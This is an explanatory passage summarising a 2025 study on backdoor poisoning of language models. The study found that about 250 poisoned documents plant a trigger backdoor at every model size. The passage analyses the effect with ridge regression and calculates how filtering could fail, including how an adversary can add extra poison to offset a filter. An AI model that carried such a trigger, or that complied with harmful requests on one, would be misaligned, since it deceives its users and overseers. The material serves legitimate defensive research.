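Language models learn from so much text that an adversary can control only a tiny share of it. For least squares, a fixed number of poisoned points matters less as the data grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoors in language models behave differently, because planting one takes nearly the same number of poisoned samples however large the training set is. The study came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others.

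The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in other tests. In one, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, a model learned through fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

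A linear model shows how this can happen. Let one input be 1 in k poisoned points and 0 in every true sample. Without this trigger the right prediction is 1, and the adversary wants −1 when it is present. With plenty of true samples, the other coefficients hardly move, and ridge regression with a fixed penalty λ gives the trigger a coefficient of

−2k/(k + λ)

The number of true samples does not appear, because none of them contains the trigger. This resembles the earlier example where an adversary outnumbers the true samples in one cell, but language models are far more complicated. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

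The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The next table shows the consequences of a rule that discards a fixed 0.1% of the training tokens, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, as in the main experiments.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Tokens discarded | Discarded tokens per poisoned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
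| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 12 million | 29 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 40 million | 95 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 million | 333 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 260 million | 619 |

Even if a rule that discards 0.1% of the data catches every poisoned document, more than 99.8% of what it discards for the largest model is clean text. Discarding that much may matter little on average, but if the rule ranks documents by loss, much of the discarded text could be rare and valuable. A rule that discards 2%, as in the 2018 backdoor test, would remove about 12,400 clean tokens for every poisoned one.

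A discarded share that matches the amount of poison at one model size does not match it at another. Discarding 0.00016% would be exactly right for the largest model, but for the smallest it would remove the equivalent of only 12 poisoned documents and leave about 238. Discarding a fixed number of documents avoids this problem, but the ranking then has to be more accurate. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the learner would have to find 250 poisoned documents among about 7 million for the smallest model and 155 million for the largest.

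A filter can stop the attack without removing all of the adversary's documents. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few in these experiments. But if the adversary knows that the filter removes 60% of its documents, it can add 625 and expect 250 to remain. If the filter removed 99%, the adversary would need to add 25,000.

Whether a loss-based filter could reach such a rate probably depends on the behaviour the adversary wants. Text that teaches a model to produce gibberish is unpredictable, so its loss should stay high, but text that switches into ordinary German stands out much less. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 method that teaches a model secret responses without including them in the training text, so filtering alone may not rule out a backdoor.

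Souly and colleagues did not test filtering the data before training, which they suggest for future work. They did find that further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.
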